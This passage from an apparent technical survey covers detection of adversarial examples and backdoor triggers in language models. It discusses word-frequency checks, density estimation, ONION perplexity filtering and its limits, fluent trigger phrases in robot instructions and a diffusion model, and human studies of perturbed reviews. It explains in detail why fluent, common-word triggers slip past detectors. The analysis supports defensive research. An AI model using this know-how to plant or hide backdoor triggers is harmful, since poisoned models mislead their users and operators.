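(Many newer tokenizers can fall back on single bytes, so they don't need a marker for unknown text. A look-alike then produces fragments instead, and the success rates for BERT may not carry over.)

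Applied to the hotel review from the beginning, the checks give these results:

| Change | Dictionary | NFKC | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| "freindly" | Flags it | No effect | Finds nothing |
| "rοom" with an omicron | Flags it | No effect | Matches "room" |
| Zero-width space in "clean" | Flags it, unless the checker discards such characters first | No effect | Matches "clean" |
| Inserted "cf" | May pass it as an abbreviation | No effect | Finds nothing |
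| Inserted "small" | Finds nothing | No effect | Finds nothing |
| "tidy" for "clean" | Finds nothing | No effect | Finds nothing |

### Looking for rare synonyms

Valid words differ in how common they are, and a program can count how often each one appears without understanding it. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) studied attacks that replace words with synonyms until a classifier mislabels a film review. In long reviews from IMDb, the substitutes were typically 12 to 16 times rarer than the original words, depending on the attack.

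Synonyms picked at random were rarer still, by a factor of about 67. Substitutes evidently tend to be rare even when an attack doesn't select for rarity, because a writer's first choice is usually a common word and most of its synonyms are less common. The gap was smaller in SST-2, a collection of short reviews. After Mozes and colleagues left out substitutes that never appeared in the training data, the rest were only about twice as rare as the originals.

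Their detector first picks out the words in a text that are rarer than a set threshold. For each one it collects words of similar meaning, and if the most common of these is more common than the word itself, it makes the swap. It then runs the classifier on both versions, the received text *X* and the rewritten text *X′*. If *y* is the label the classifier gave *X*, and *f* is its confidence in a label, the detector flags the text when

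$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma$$

The threshold γ controls the number of false alarms. Mozes and colleagues set it so that the detector flagged at most 10% of normal reviews in a trial set.

In one of their examples, an attack replaced "smart" and "sweet" in a favourable review with "impertinent" and "odoriferous". The classifier then called the review negative with 56.3% confidence. The detector put "smart" and "sweet" back, and the classifier rated the review as positive with 99.9% confidence. Confidence in "negative" had dropped by about 56 percentage points, which gave the attack away. (Few readers would have needed the detector here.)

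When the victim model was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, the method caught 76 to 92% of the altered IMDb reviews and falsely flagged 9.3% of normal ones. On the short reviews, it caught 57 to 75% and falsely flagged 11.4%. Its F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, ranged from 82.3 to 91.4% on IMDb and from 67.7 to 80.3% on the short reviews. The method did better than a more elaborate detector built on BERT in most of the tests.

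An attacker can try to evade the method by choosing substitutes as common as the original words. When Mozes and colleagues imposed this limit on adversarial examples, the attacks became much weaker because fewer substitutes were available. The method offers little protection against backdoors, however, because their triggers can be common words from the start.

### Looking for unusual texts inside the model

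Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, ignored the individual words and examined how the victim model represents the whole text. Just before BERT chooses a label, it has condensed the text into 768 numbers. Normal texts of one class form a cluster, and an adversarial example often lies outside it. The method describes the cluster for class *k* by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the texts spread in each direction. The density at a text's position *z* is then

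$$p(z \mid y = k) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)\right)$$

The detector flags texts with a low density. A text gets a low density if it lies far from the mean in a direction where normal texts vary little. Estimating the spread in 768 dimensions is unreliable, so Yoo and colleagues first reduced each text's 768 numbers to 100. They also estimated the mean and spread from the most compact part of the cluster, so that a few odd training texts wouldn't distort them.

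They compared the methods by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random altered text as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%. Density estimation had the highest AUC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. These are the results for BERT:

| How the attack chooses words | Frequency, IMDb | Density, IMDb | Frequency, short reviews | Density, short reviews |
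|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a thesaurus (PWWS) | 90.8 | 95.2 | 86.7 | 86.6 |
| By similarity of meaning (TextFooler) | 87.1 | 97.7 | 73.6 | 87.7 |
| The same, with stricter limits on similarity | 78.4 | 98.7 | – | – |
| BERT proposes words that fit the context (BAE) | 70.9 | 96.9 | 60.3 | 81.0 |

The frequency method did worst against BAE, which uses a language model to suggest substitutes. On short reviews it was only somewhat better than guessing. BAE's words suit their context better than thesaurus entries do, and they are probably also less rare, so their frequency gives less evidence of an attack. Density estimation works better because it responds to the effect on the victim model, and even a fluent word must have some effect for the attack to work.

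False alarms are a practical obstacle. At a setting that flags 10% of normal texts, density estimation caught 93.8% of the BAE attacks on IMDb reviews. If 100 of 100,000 reviews were altered, it would catch about 94 of them and flag 9,990 normal ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged reviews would be altered ones. A stricter setting would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

Attackers can also adapt. Yoo and colleagues let TextFooler keep changing words after BERT had given the wrong label, to push the text deeper into the wrong cluster. This lowered the AUC of density estimation from 97.7 to 94.7 but slightly raised the AUC of word-frequency detection, from 87.1 to 87.9. An attacker who knew everything about the model could evade density estimation altogether, but only with texts that had more grammatical errors and strayed further from the original meaning.

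Both methods were developed when attacks usually targeted classifiers the size of BERT, and they rely on a fixed set of labels. A chatbot that writes free text has no single label whose confidence could drop, and no ready-made clusters to measure. Density estimation has a further problem with backdoors, because it may learn to treat texts with the trigger as normal if the training set already contains them.

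### What a common word leaves to find

The adjective "small" is in every English dictionary, and all its letters are Latin. It's so common that the frequency method would probably never replace it. Density estimation would detect it only if the word gave the text an unusual internal representation in the model.

Within one text, the remaining clue is how well the word fits the words around it. Every word in "the small was clean" is valid and common, but the sentence isn't ordinary English the way "the small room was clean" is. To tell them apart, a program needs information about which words go together, which usually comes from another language model.

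## Why do detectors based on a language model miss fluent words?

Detectors based on a language model flag words that are improbable in their sentence. They catch most nonsense words and many ordinary words inserted at random. They tend to miss a trigger that fits its sentence, because the model assigns it about the same probability as the harmless words around it.

### Deleting one word at a time

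Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, introduced the best-known detector of this kind. It checks each text before the victim model processes it:

1. Compute the perplexity of the whole text, $p_0$, with a scoring model. Qi and colleagues used GPT-2.
2. Delete each word in turn, putting the previous one back, and compute the perplexity of what remains. This gives a value $p_i$ for each word *i*.
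3. Score each word by the fall in perplexity, $f_i = p_0 - p_i$.
4. Remove every word that scores above a threshold, and pass the rest of the text to the victim model.

A high score means that removing the word makes the text more predictable to the scoring model. The system's owner can choose the threshold by testing different values on normal texts. Qi and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0 when no such texts are available.

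In an invented example, a sentence has ten tokens with an average surprisal of 4 nats, so its perplexity is $e^4 = 54.6$. Someone inserts an eleventh token. Deleting it restores the original sentence, so $p_i$ is 54.6. For a nonsense word with a surprisal of 12 nats, the score is

$$f = \exp\left(\frac{40 + 12}{11}\right) - 54.6 = 113.0 - 54.6 = 58.4$$

A fluent adjective with a surprisal of 3.5 nats lowers the perplexity to 52.2, so its score is −2.4. The table also includes a misspelled word that replaces one of the ten tokens with three fragments, and a harmless but slightly unusual word in the same sentence as the adjective.

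| Word deleted | Perplexity with it | Perplexity without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense word (12 nats) | 113.0 | 54.6 | 58.4 |
| Misspelled word (20 nats over three tokens) | 106.3 | 54.6 | 51.7 |
| Fluent adjective (3.5 nats) | 52.2 | 54.6 | −2.4 |
| Harmless word beside the adjective (6 nats) | 52.2 | 42.5 | 9.7 |

Any threshold low enough to remove the adjective would also remove the harmless word.

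These figures assume that the other tokens keep their surprisals. In real text, a nonsense word often makes the words after it more surprising, which raises its score. But if the sentence needs a word, deleting it makes the following words more surprising, which lowers the deleted word's score. If deleting the misspelled word adds 3 nats in this way, its score falls from 51.7 to 30.1, which is still far above the adjective's.

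Under the same assumption, a one-token word has a positive score exactly when its surprisal is above the average of the other tokens. A threshold of 0 would then remove the more surprising words from almost any sentence, including harmless ones. In practice, the gaps keep many of these words from being removed.

Like other changes in perplexity, the scores shrink as texts get longer. The 12-nat nonsense word scores only 2.2 in a 200-token text with the same average surprisal. The scores also rise with the text's average surprisal. A word that raises the average by 0.5 nats scores 4.8 if the average was 2 and 35.4 if it was 4. A variant in *Two-in-One* (2023) avoids this second problem by scoring the change in average surprisal, which is 0.5 in both cases.

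### What ONION caught in 2020

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on film reviews, tweets and news stories, with backdoors in BERT and in an older type of network. Most of the triggers were inserted words, and most of the backdoors worked nearly every time. ONION lowered the attack success rate by about 56 percentage points on average, and it lowered accuracy on normal texts by about one point.

In a test on a BERT backdoor triggered by a rare string in short film reviews, ONION removed the string from 76% of the reviews that contained it. The attack succeeded on 18% of those reviews and 100% of the rest, so nearly all of the protection came from removing the trigger itself.

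ONION also removed an average of 0.63 words from each normal review, mostly rare ones. The harmless word "soccer" scored 86.90 in one review and the trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in another, so no single threshold could remove "mb" and keep "soccer". Losing these words did little harm to the classifier, which can usually classify a review with a word missing, but it would matter more in a system that has to follow exact instructions.

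These results come from a time when attackers mostly inserted text without regard to context. Qi and colleagues acknowledged that ONION would have difficulty detecting inserted sentences that fit their context and triggers that replace words.

### Why a probable word escapes

The scoring model and the victim model usually learn from similar kinds of text, so they usually assign similar probabilities to a word in a given sentence. The detector treats low surprisal as a sign of normal text, so it misses a fluent trigger as long as the two models' probabilities are similar. An attacker doesn't need access to the scoring model to choose such a trigger, since people write probable words all the time. A typo stands out because its fragments are improbable together.

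A lower threshold helps only if the system's owner can accept more false alarms. In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested ONION against backdoors in BERT. They set it to reject about 5% of normal texts and counted the triggered texts it missed.

| Texts | Missed with a rare word as trigger | Missed with a sentence as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 17.4% | 100% |
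| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 12.8% | 81.4% |
| Tweets | 23.2% | 100% |

This seems to conflict with Qi and colleagues' finding that ONION lowered the success of a sentence trigger against BERT by 24 to 63 percentage points. But they used ONION to clean texts, and removing a few words from the trigger sentence may be enough to stop it from activating the backdoor. They also allowed more mistakes, and ONION removed at least one word from 29% of the normal film reviews they studied closely.

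ONION's results also vary on large language models. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested it against several newer backdoors, always with GPT-2 as the scoring model. On a collection of questions, one attack's success rate after cleaning was between 1.6 and 50.2%, while three others still worked at least 97.8% of the time. The effect depended on the victim model as well as the attack, so a fall in the success rate partly reflects how each victim model responds to a damaged trigger.

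There is less evidence on single fluent words. In *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (Chen, Cheng and Huang, 2023), the trigger for a translation model was the surname "Brunson" in place of "him" or "her", as in "I want to ask Brunson to reconsider his action." ONION found between 0% and 3.9% of the triggers, depending on the dataset and threshold. Chen, Cheng and Huang concluded that ONION doesn't work against these triggers. But they used thresholds of 50 and 100, while Qi and colleagues recommended 0 as the fallback. A threshold of 100 would have missed even the nonsense word "mb" in the example above, so the test doesn't show how often ONION would miss the name at a normal setting.

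A replacement is also harder for ONION to detect than an insertion. Deleting the inserted word "small" from "the small room" restores the original phrase, but when "Brunson" has replaced "him", deleting the name doesn't bring "him" back. ONION never compares "Brunson" with "him", which would show whether the name is odd.

### How much any test on one text can achieve

Mathematics sets a limit on every detector that judges one text at a time, including those that don't use a language model. Let *P* be the distribution of clean texts and *Q* the distribution of triggered ones. A detector flags some set *A* of texts. Its false-positive rate is the probability *P*(*A*) that a clean text falls in this set, and its true-positive rate is *Q*(*A*). The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set:

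$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |Q(A) - P(A)|$$

The difference for the detector's own set can't be larger than this, so

$$\text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate} \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives the general form of this inequality, which also covers detectors that make some decisions at random. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no text can come from both. If the distance is 0.2, a detector that flags 5% of clean texts can catch at most 25% of triggered ones.

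The best possible detector flags exactly the texts that are more probable under *Q* than under *P*. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives a short proof that this detector reaches the limit. It still makes mistakes where the distributions overlap, because those texts could have come from either source. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) and *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) apply the same reasoning to distinguishing human writing from AI writing.

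The total variation distance between clean and triggered reviews can be large even when the trigger is fluent. Suppose that triggered reviews look exactly like clean reviews that contain the trigger word, and that a share *f* of clean reviews contain it. The distance is then 1 − *f*, or 0.95 for a word that appears in 5% of clean reviews. Someone who knew that word could search for it and flag every triggered review but only 5% of the clean ones. The distance approaches 0 only for a word as common as "the", which would set off the backdoor on almost every review.

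A detector that relies on perplexity does much worse than this because it averages over the whole text to get one number, which loses the information about which word the review contains. The same limit applies to these numbers. If the perplexities of clean and triggered reviews have a total variation distance of 0.03, no perplexity threshold can catch more than 8% of triggered reviews while flagging 5% of clean ones, even when the distance between the texts themselves is 0.95.

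Detection is also hard because the defender usually doesn't know the trigger. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that without this knowledge, if the number of possible inputs is unlimited, every detector has some attack against which it does no better than guessing, even when attacks have to change the data a great deal. With a finite number of inputs, detection is possible in principle, but it can require more data than anyone could collect. For small black-and-white images of handwritten digits, a detector of backdoored training sets would need at least 10<sup>116</sup> examples to keep its error rate at 10%.

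Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker or the data. ONION assumes that the trigger is improbable in its context, which a well-placed "small" is not. (A defender who can pool evidence over many texts isn't bound by the limit for a single text.)

### Fluent phrases in instructions to robots

In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ONION on triggers chosen for their fluency. The models they attacked turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each trigger is a phrase at the start of the instruction, such as "From the robot's perspective," that makes the robot fail in a particular way, for example by closing its gripper too early.

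A language model wrote several candidate phrases for each kind of failure, and Liu and colleagues kept those that gave the instructions the lowest perplexity. The four phrases they used hardly changed it:

| Group of tasks | Perplexity, clean | Perplexity with a trigger, by phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 22.1 | 23.7 to 28.1 |
| Spatial | 27.4 | 27.5 to 31.7 |
| Goal | 42.1 | 38.2 to 47.6 |
| Long | 25.5 | 25.1 to 29.7 |

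Perplexity differs more between groups of tasks than between clean and triggered instructions. Clean instructions in the "Goal" group have a higher average perplexity than triggered instructions in any other group, so a single threshold would mostly separate instructions by task group rather than by whether they contain a trigger. In two of the groups, adding the phrase about the robot's perspective lowered the instructions' perplexity.

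Liu and colleagues then ran ONION on 37 clean and 148 triggered instructions. They counted a trigger as detected if ONION removed at least one of its tokens.

| Threshold | Triggers detected | Clean instructions altered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 48.6% |
| 0 (default) | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| −1 | 16.2% | 86.5% |
| −5 (most aggressive) | 56.8% | 94.6% |

With a negative threshold, ONION also removes words that make the text slightly more ordinary. At −5, it caught over half of the triggers but damaged nearly every clean instruction. It never removed a whole trigger phrase at any setting. Even at the default threshold, it altered most clean instructions, so it seems badly suited to these short texts even when there is no attack.

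At the most aggressive setting, ONION detected two of the four phrases in 36 of 37 instructions each, another in 12, and the one about the robot's perspective in none. Choosing phrases by their overall perplexity evidently didn't make them equally hard to detect.

Liu and colleagues also asked a general-purpose language model, through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, whether someone had maliciously modified each instruction. It labelled all 185 as clean. Each phrase is harmless in itself, and the model received neither the clean version nor any other instruction to compare it with, so it had little evidence of tampering.

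A detector that deletes one word at a time can miss a fluent phrase. Deleting one word from "From the robot's perspective" leaves a broken phrase, which raises the perplexity and gives the deleted word a low score. This applies only partly to single-word triggers. The sentence is complete without an inserted "small", so that word's score depends mostly on its own surprisal. A detector that deleted whole phrases might do better against phrase triggers, but their low perplexity suggests that the improvement would be limited.

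### Common words in odd places

Qi and colleagues also inserted words of different frequencies at random positions, where even common words often don't fit, and measured how far ONION lowered the attack success rate. These are the falls for BERT, in percentage points:

| Trigger words | Short film reviews | Tweets | News stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare strings | 59.7 | 47.3 | 47.7 |
| Medium-frequency words | 67.1 | 77.5 | 86.5 |
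| High-frequency words | 54.7 | 75.5 | 86.7 |

In the film reviews, which contained one trigger word each, common words were no safer from ONION than rare strings, except that the most frequent words were slightly safer. In the tweets, which contained three trigger words each, and the news stories, which contained five, ONION worked better against common words than against rare strings. The backdoors may explain part of this difference, since some may keep working after ONION removes most of the trigger words and others may not. But the results contradict the idea that every dictionary word is hard to detect.

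### Scoring models disagree

How well a word seems to fit depends partly on the model scoring it. In *MSDT*, Roh, Cheng and Fang (2022) replaced GPT-2 with BERT, which uses the words on both sides. Their method hides each word in turn, adds up the log probabilities BERT gives the hidden words, and looks for words whose deletion changes this total by an unusual amount. They tested it only on nonsense triggers such as "mn" and "tq".

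On news stories, the new method lowered the attack success rate by 78.0 percentage points, compared with 47.7 for ONION, but it reduced accuracy on normal texts by 11.3 points, compared with 0.4 for ONION. On short film reviews, ONION lowered the success rate slightly more, by 84.4 points compared with 79.5. Neither scoring model was better in every comparison, even on triggers that any reader would notice.

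The scoring model should also be trained on the kind of text it checks. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) therefore applied ONION to programs using CodeGPT, a GPT-2-style model trained on program code.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of scoring the same triggers. Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in hidden words, several at a time and in any order, so they can also estimate the probability of any word in a prompt. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that each method detected at a false-positive rate of 5%, for five sets of backdoors in the model LLaDA.

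| What the backdoor does | GPT-2 perplexity | ONION with GPT-2 | LLaDA's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds malicious code | 11% | 29% | 80% |
| Bypasses safety training | 28% | 51% | 64% |
| Changes an attribute | 14% | 19% | 59% |
| Adds chosen content | 10% | 12% | 47% |
| Average of eight backdoors from a second attack | 35% | 56% | 51% |

The methods differ in more than the scoring model, so the table doesn't isolate the scoring model's effect. But a trigger that scores as ordinary under GPT-2 can evidently score as much less ordinary under another model, so an attacker who checks a trigger against one model can't be sure it will pass another.

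Wang, Lin and colleagues then built a detector that asks how much a word owes to its context. It compares the probability *c* of the word given the rest of the prompt with its probability *m* when the whole prompt is hidden, and computes

$$\text{independence} = \frac{m}{m + c}$$

A word that is equally probable either way scores 0.5 for independence. The detector multiplies this score by the word's influence, which is how much the model's predicted answer changes when the word is hidden. Neither measure was reliable alone. For the content backdoor in LLaDA, influence did no better than chance. In the second attack on the same model, independence alone detected only 66% of triggered prompts, while the two measures together detected 99%.

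The combined detector also caught the ordinary words "please", "given" and "function" every time at a false-positive rate of 5%. These words came at the start of the prompt regardless of its topic, so the context may not have made them much more likely. A word chosen to suit each prompt would be harder to catch. If "small" has a probability of 0.1% without context and 3% before "room", its independence is only 0.03, and it would need about 15 times as much influence as a word with an independence of 0.5 to reach the same score.

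### Fluent text that makes no sense

A trigger can also have low perplexity without making sense in its context. Once a sentence about an unrelated topic has begun, the rest of its words can all be probable, and perplexity averages any improbability from the change of topic over the whole text.

*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) reports that its triggers evade perplexity-based checks such as ONION. The experimenters also asked people to pick the triggered text out of five by how natural it seemed, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. For one backdoor, people were right 97.1% of the time because the trigger sentence didn't match the topic and style of the surrounding text. Rewriting the trigger sentences to suit the topic made them only somewhat harder to spot. When the trigger was a topic instead of a fixed sentence, people did worse than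 guessing.

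## Do human readers notice character changes more than word changes?

Readers find typos more suspicious than most synonyms chosen with care. But in the one study that directly compared typos with words predicted by a language model, readers found the predicted words at least as suspicious, even though such words tend to pass a perplexity check. The answer also depends on what experimenters ask readers, because people who see a typo usually blame the writer rather than a computer.

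### One character attack and three word attacks

In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) tested both kinds of change on the same kind of reader. They used four attack programs to alter 603 short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes so that a BERT classifier misjudged them. One program added typing errors by swapping, dropping or adding letters, or by changing a letter as if someone had hit the wrong key. The other three replaced words. Alzantot and TextFooler look for synonyms, and Alzantot also uses a language model to narrow down the choice. BAE takes its replacements from BERT's predictions.

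Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk gave 3,715 ratings. They saw one sentence at a time and never saw two versions of the same sentence. They knew that people had written all the sentences and that a computer had changed characters or words in some of them to fool another computer. A rating of 1 meant the worker was very confident that the sentence was human text with no changes, 3 meant uncertain, and 5 meant very confident that a computer had changed it.

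| Version of the review | Mean suspiciousness | Rated 4 or 5 | Words changed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17% | – |
| Synonyms (Alzantot) | 2.23 | 21% | 12% |
| Synonyms (TextFooler) | 2.24 | 21% | 8% |
| Typing errors | 2.55 | 30% | 6% |
| BERT's predictions (BAE) | 2.68 | 35% | 7% |

(The last column is an estimate from a score that measures how many words two texts share.)

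In statistical tests, the originals and both synonym attacks formed one group, and the typing errors and BAE formed another. The synonym attacks came close to differing significantly from the originals, so readers probably sensed something odd in them. But they aroused less suspicion than the typing errors, even though they changed more words. Reviews in this collection average 21 words, so a typical review with typing errors had about one misspelled word, and a typical Alzantot review had two or three replaced words.

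This result is mixed evidence for the claim that fluent words are harder to notice. Two word attacks did better than typos, as the claim predicts. But BAE had the worst score of all, although its gap to the typos was too small to be significant. It should have done best if a language model's predictions were a good guide to what people find natural. Alzantot, which starts from synonyms and uses a language model only to choose among them, did no better than TextFooler, which has no such step. In this test, staying close to the original meaning seems to have helped more than being probable in the sentence.

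None of the attacks was obvious to readers. They gave a 1 or a 2 to 60% of the misspelled reviews and 55% of the BAE ones, so most of the altered sentences passed as human even among people looking for them. The test did not include homoglyphs or invisible characters, which readers can't see.

### How a word can fit the grammar and miss the meaning

Synonym attacks can choose words that don't fit the sentence. A program that looks up synonyms for "poor" without regard to context may turn "The restaurant service was poor" into "The restaurant service was broke". To avoid this, *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides, or masks, a word and uses BERT to suggest replacements, a technique known as masked-model substitution. BERT can use the words on both sides of the gap, so it is more likely to suggest "terrible".

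BERT doesn't receive the masked word, so it can't tell what the writer meant to say there. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's example, "the food was good", BERT may well propose "bad" in place of "good". If it gave "good" a probability of 20% and "bad" 3% (invented numbers), their surprisals would be 1.6 and 3.5 nats. A detector based on surprisal would flag neither word, even though the substitution reverses the meaning of the sentence.

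BAE is designed to prevent this by accepting only words of the same part of speech and only sentences that a neural network rates as similar to the original. These filters often fail. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked readers whether reviews were positive or negative. Their answers matched the original label for 88.8% of unaltered reviews and 85.9% of those altered by TextFooler, but only 55.4% of those altered by BAE, which is little better than chance.

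A BAE word also needn't be very probable. The program considers BERT's 50 most likely words for each gap and picks one that misleads the classifier if it can, and that word may be far down the list. In one example from Garg and Ramakrishnan, a film that "offers many delights" becomes a movie that "offers enough delights". The new phrase is grammatical, but few critics would write it. A version of BAE that inserts words turned "This film" into "This lovely film platform". A reader would pass over "lovely" because it reads naturally, but "platform" makes no sense there.

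Automatic similarity scores barely predict which sentences readers find suspicious. Tonni and colleagues compared readers' suspiciousness ratings with eleven such scores, some of which count shared words while others use neural networks to compare meanings. The correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.02, so even the best score, BLEURT, accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the ratings. BLEURT's averages did distinguish the more suspicious attacks from the less suspicious ones. They were 0.49 and 0.45 for the two synonym attacks, 0.16 for BAE and 0.13 for the typing errors.

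Tonni and colleagues also trained models to predict the ratings from the text. The best model's predictions had a correlation with the ratings of 0.52 over all sentences and 0.49 on the misspelled ones, but only 0.15 on the BAE ones. A model trained only on unaltered reviews did almost as well on misspelled reviews (0.43) as on unaltered ones (0.45). Much of the suspicion about misspelled reviews evidently came from how the original reviews were written. The same model could barely predict the ratings of BAE reviews (0.08), which suggests that the replaced words mattered more in those.

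Unaltered sentences can also look suspicious. In an earlier test by John Morris and colleagues, which Tonni and colleagues describe, ten people judged whether a computer had altered each review. Five of them suspected a genuine review containing the words "tearjerker", "brogue" and "accentuating", and five suspected TextFooler's version of it. In another review, TextFooler changed "something really rather special" to "something really rather singular", and nine out of ten readers took both versions for human writing. But when it changed "paper thin supporting characters" to "paper lean favours qualities", the number of suspicious readers rose from one to seven. The same attack can produce both fluent and absurd replacements, and its average score does not show the difference.

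### Nine word attacks and no typos

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest of these surveys, with 378 participants and nine attacks that replace words. They left out character attacks because they considered them easy to spot and easy to reverse with a spelling checker. Their results therefore show how well people notice replaced words, but not whether typos are easier or harder to notice.

Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time. For each review, they answered questions about sentiment, grammar and clarity, then decided whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Participants suspected computer alteration in 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the unaltered ones. The table shows six of the nine attacks.

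| Attack | Texts suspected | Changed words found | Sentiment matched the original label | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA (a faster Alzantot) | 46.5% | 47.5% | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| BAE | 50.6% | 35.1% | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.9% | 45.4% | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 45.0% | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.9% | 30.3% | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 68.5% | 46.7% | 63.5% | 1.99 |

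Overall, participants found 45.28% of the changed words, but they were asked to identify them only in texts they had called altered. Across all altered texts, the share would be closer to 27%. In a separate part of the survey, where they knew how many words to look for, they found 52.38%.

BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack all use masked language models. Participants suspected an average of 57% of the texts from these three attacks and 61% of the texts from the other six, so using a masked language model made texts at most slightly less suspicious. It did make the changed words harder to locate in texts from BAE and BERT-Attack. Readers may sense that something is wrong with a sentence without being able to identify the changed word, particularly when each word is grammatical in context.

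Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated as unclear, but only 25.5% of those they rated as very clear, which is close to the rate for unaltered texts. A replacement that leaves the sentence easy to understand is therefore hard for people to notice. This agrees with the low scores for synonyms in the study by Tonni and colleagues, and helps explain how BAE could do fairly well here while losing the original meaning. People have no reason to suspect "the food was bad", because it is a clear sentence that somebody might have written. But they would also agree with a classifier that called the review negative, so the attack would have achieved little.

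The grammar finding reported by Dyrmishi and colleagues may be reversed. According to their paper, participants suspected texts less often when they reported grammar errors (44.6%) than when they reported none (73.0%), which would fit the idea that people regard mistakes as human. But the questionnaire asked whether the text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant no errors, and the published table gives the two figures under "yes" and "no". If the analysis took "yes" to mean errors, the finding is the wrong way round. Participants also seemed to report fewer errors as more words changed, whereas a grammar-checking program found more, which also suggests a reversal.

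Suspicion also rose with the number of changed words, which matters for backdoors because their triggers may be a single word. All nine attacks replace words in texts of at most 50 words. Dyrmishi and colleagues caution that people may react differently to insertions, so the survey is not direct evidence about an inserted adjective like "small" in the hotel review.

### Why the studies disagree about BAE

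Dyrmishi and colleagues found BAE less suspicious than TextFooler, and two smaller tests had the same result. Garg and Ramakrishnan had three people rate the naturalness of reviews from 1 to 5. In two collections with clear scores, unaltered reviews got 4.26 and 4.35, reviews with BAE's word replacements got 3.91 and 3.89, and those with TextFooler's got 3.17 and 3.41. In *BBAEG* (2021), two biomedical experts also rated BAE above TextFooler, by 3.95 to 3.78 and by 3.89 to 3.55. Tonni and colleagues found the reverse and say they are not sure why.

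The results may differ partly because the studies defined "natural" differently. Garg and Ramakrishnan asked readers about a sentence's grammar and how likely it was to come from the original collection. *BBAEG* defined naturalness as grammar and similarity to the original. BAE's words come from a model that is good at grammar, so questions about grammar favour it. Tonni and colleagues asked only whether a computer had altered the text, and a word that is grammatical but makes no sense is good evidence that one had.

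This can't explain the disagreement with Dyrmishi and colleagues, who also asked about alteration. The difference between a five-point scale and a yes-or-no question can't explain it either, because readers still suspect BAE more often than TextFooler (35% to 21%) when only ratings of 4 and 5 are counted.

The amount of change is a more promising explanation. Tonni and colleagues used reviews in which TextFooler and BAE had replaced only about 7 or 8% of the words, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues chose examples spread evenly over rates of up to 40%. TextFooler's synonyms may be harmless individually but turn a sentence into nonsense when there are many, while BAE's words at least keep the grammar intact. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would also help explain why participants in the larger survey suspected TextFooler's texts so much more often.

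The same design favored FGA, which aroused the least suspicion of the nine attacks. FGA and IGA never change more than 20% of the words, so participants saw no heavily altered texts from either. IGA's texts still aroused suspicion 59.1% of the time, so this limit can't fully explain FGA's low suspicion.

The texts and instructions differed too. Dyrmishi and colleagues mixed film reviews with reviews of local businesses, and told participants that a program had replaced some words with others. The workers in the other study were also watching for changed characters. Any of these differences could have affected the ranking, so we can't safely conclude that BAE's words are generally more or less natural than TextFooler's.

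### Names, endings and foreign words

In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (2025), the same three researchers looked for the kinds of word change that make readers stumble. They noticed that the most suspicious sentences often contained an altered name, a word with the wrong grammatical form, or a foreign word. For example, TextFooler had changed "from the us and china" to "from the us and porcelain", "technical" to "technician", and "bill" to "lois", French for "laws".

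People saw 1,800 customer reviews next to TextFooler's versions, with the changed words in colour, and rated how close the two were from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different).

| Kind of change | Pairs | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,800 | 2.82 |
| Altered name | 100 | 3.12 |
| Wrong grammatical form | 598 | 2.84 |
| Foreign word | 22 | 2.78 |

Only altered names made a statistically significant difference, and the three kinds of change together explained less than 1% of the variation in the scores. There were only 22 foreign words, so the test could easily have missed an effect from them. The experimenters then stopped TextFooler from making any of the three changes in the 449 pairs that had scored 4 or 5, and 247 of these got better scores from new raters. However, some of the original scores were probably bad by chance, so a second round of ratings would have improved the average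 anyway.

This method measures how different two versions of a text seem when compared, rather than stealth, since people who encounter a trigger usually see only the altered version. People who see both versions know that "porcelain" replaced "China". A customer who reads only the altered review has to work that out, though in this case the phrase is strange enough to stand out on its own. Changing one city to another would score as a large difference when the two versions are compared, but someone who saw only one version wouldn't notice it.

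### Typos that look like somebody's mistake

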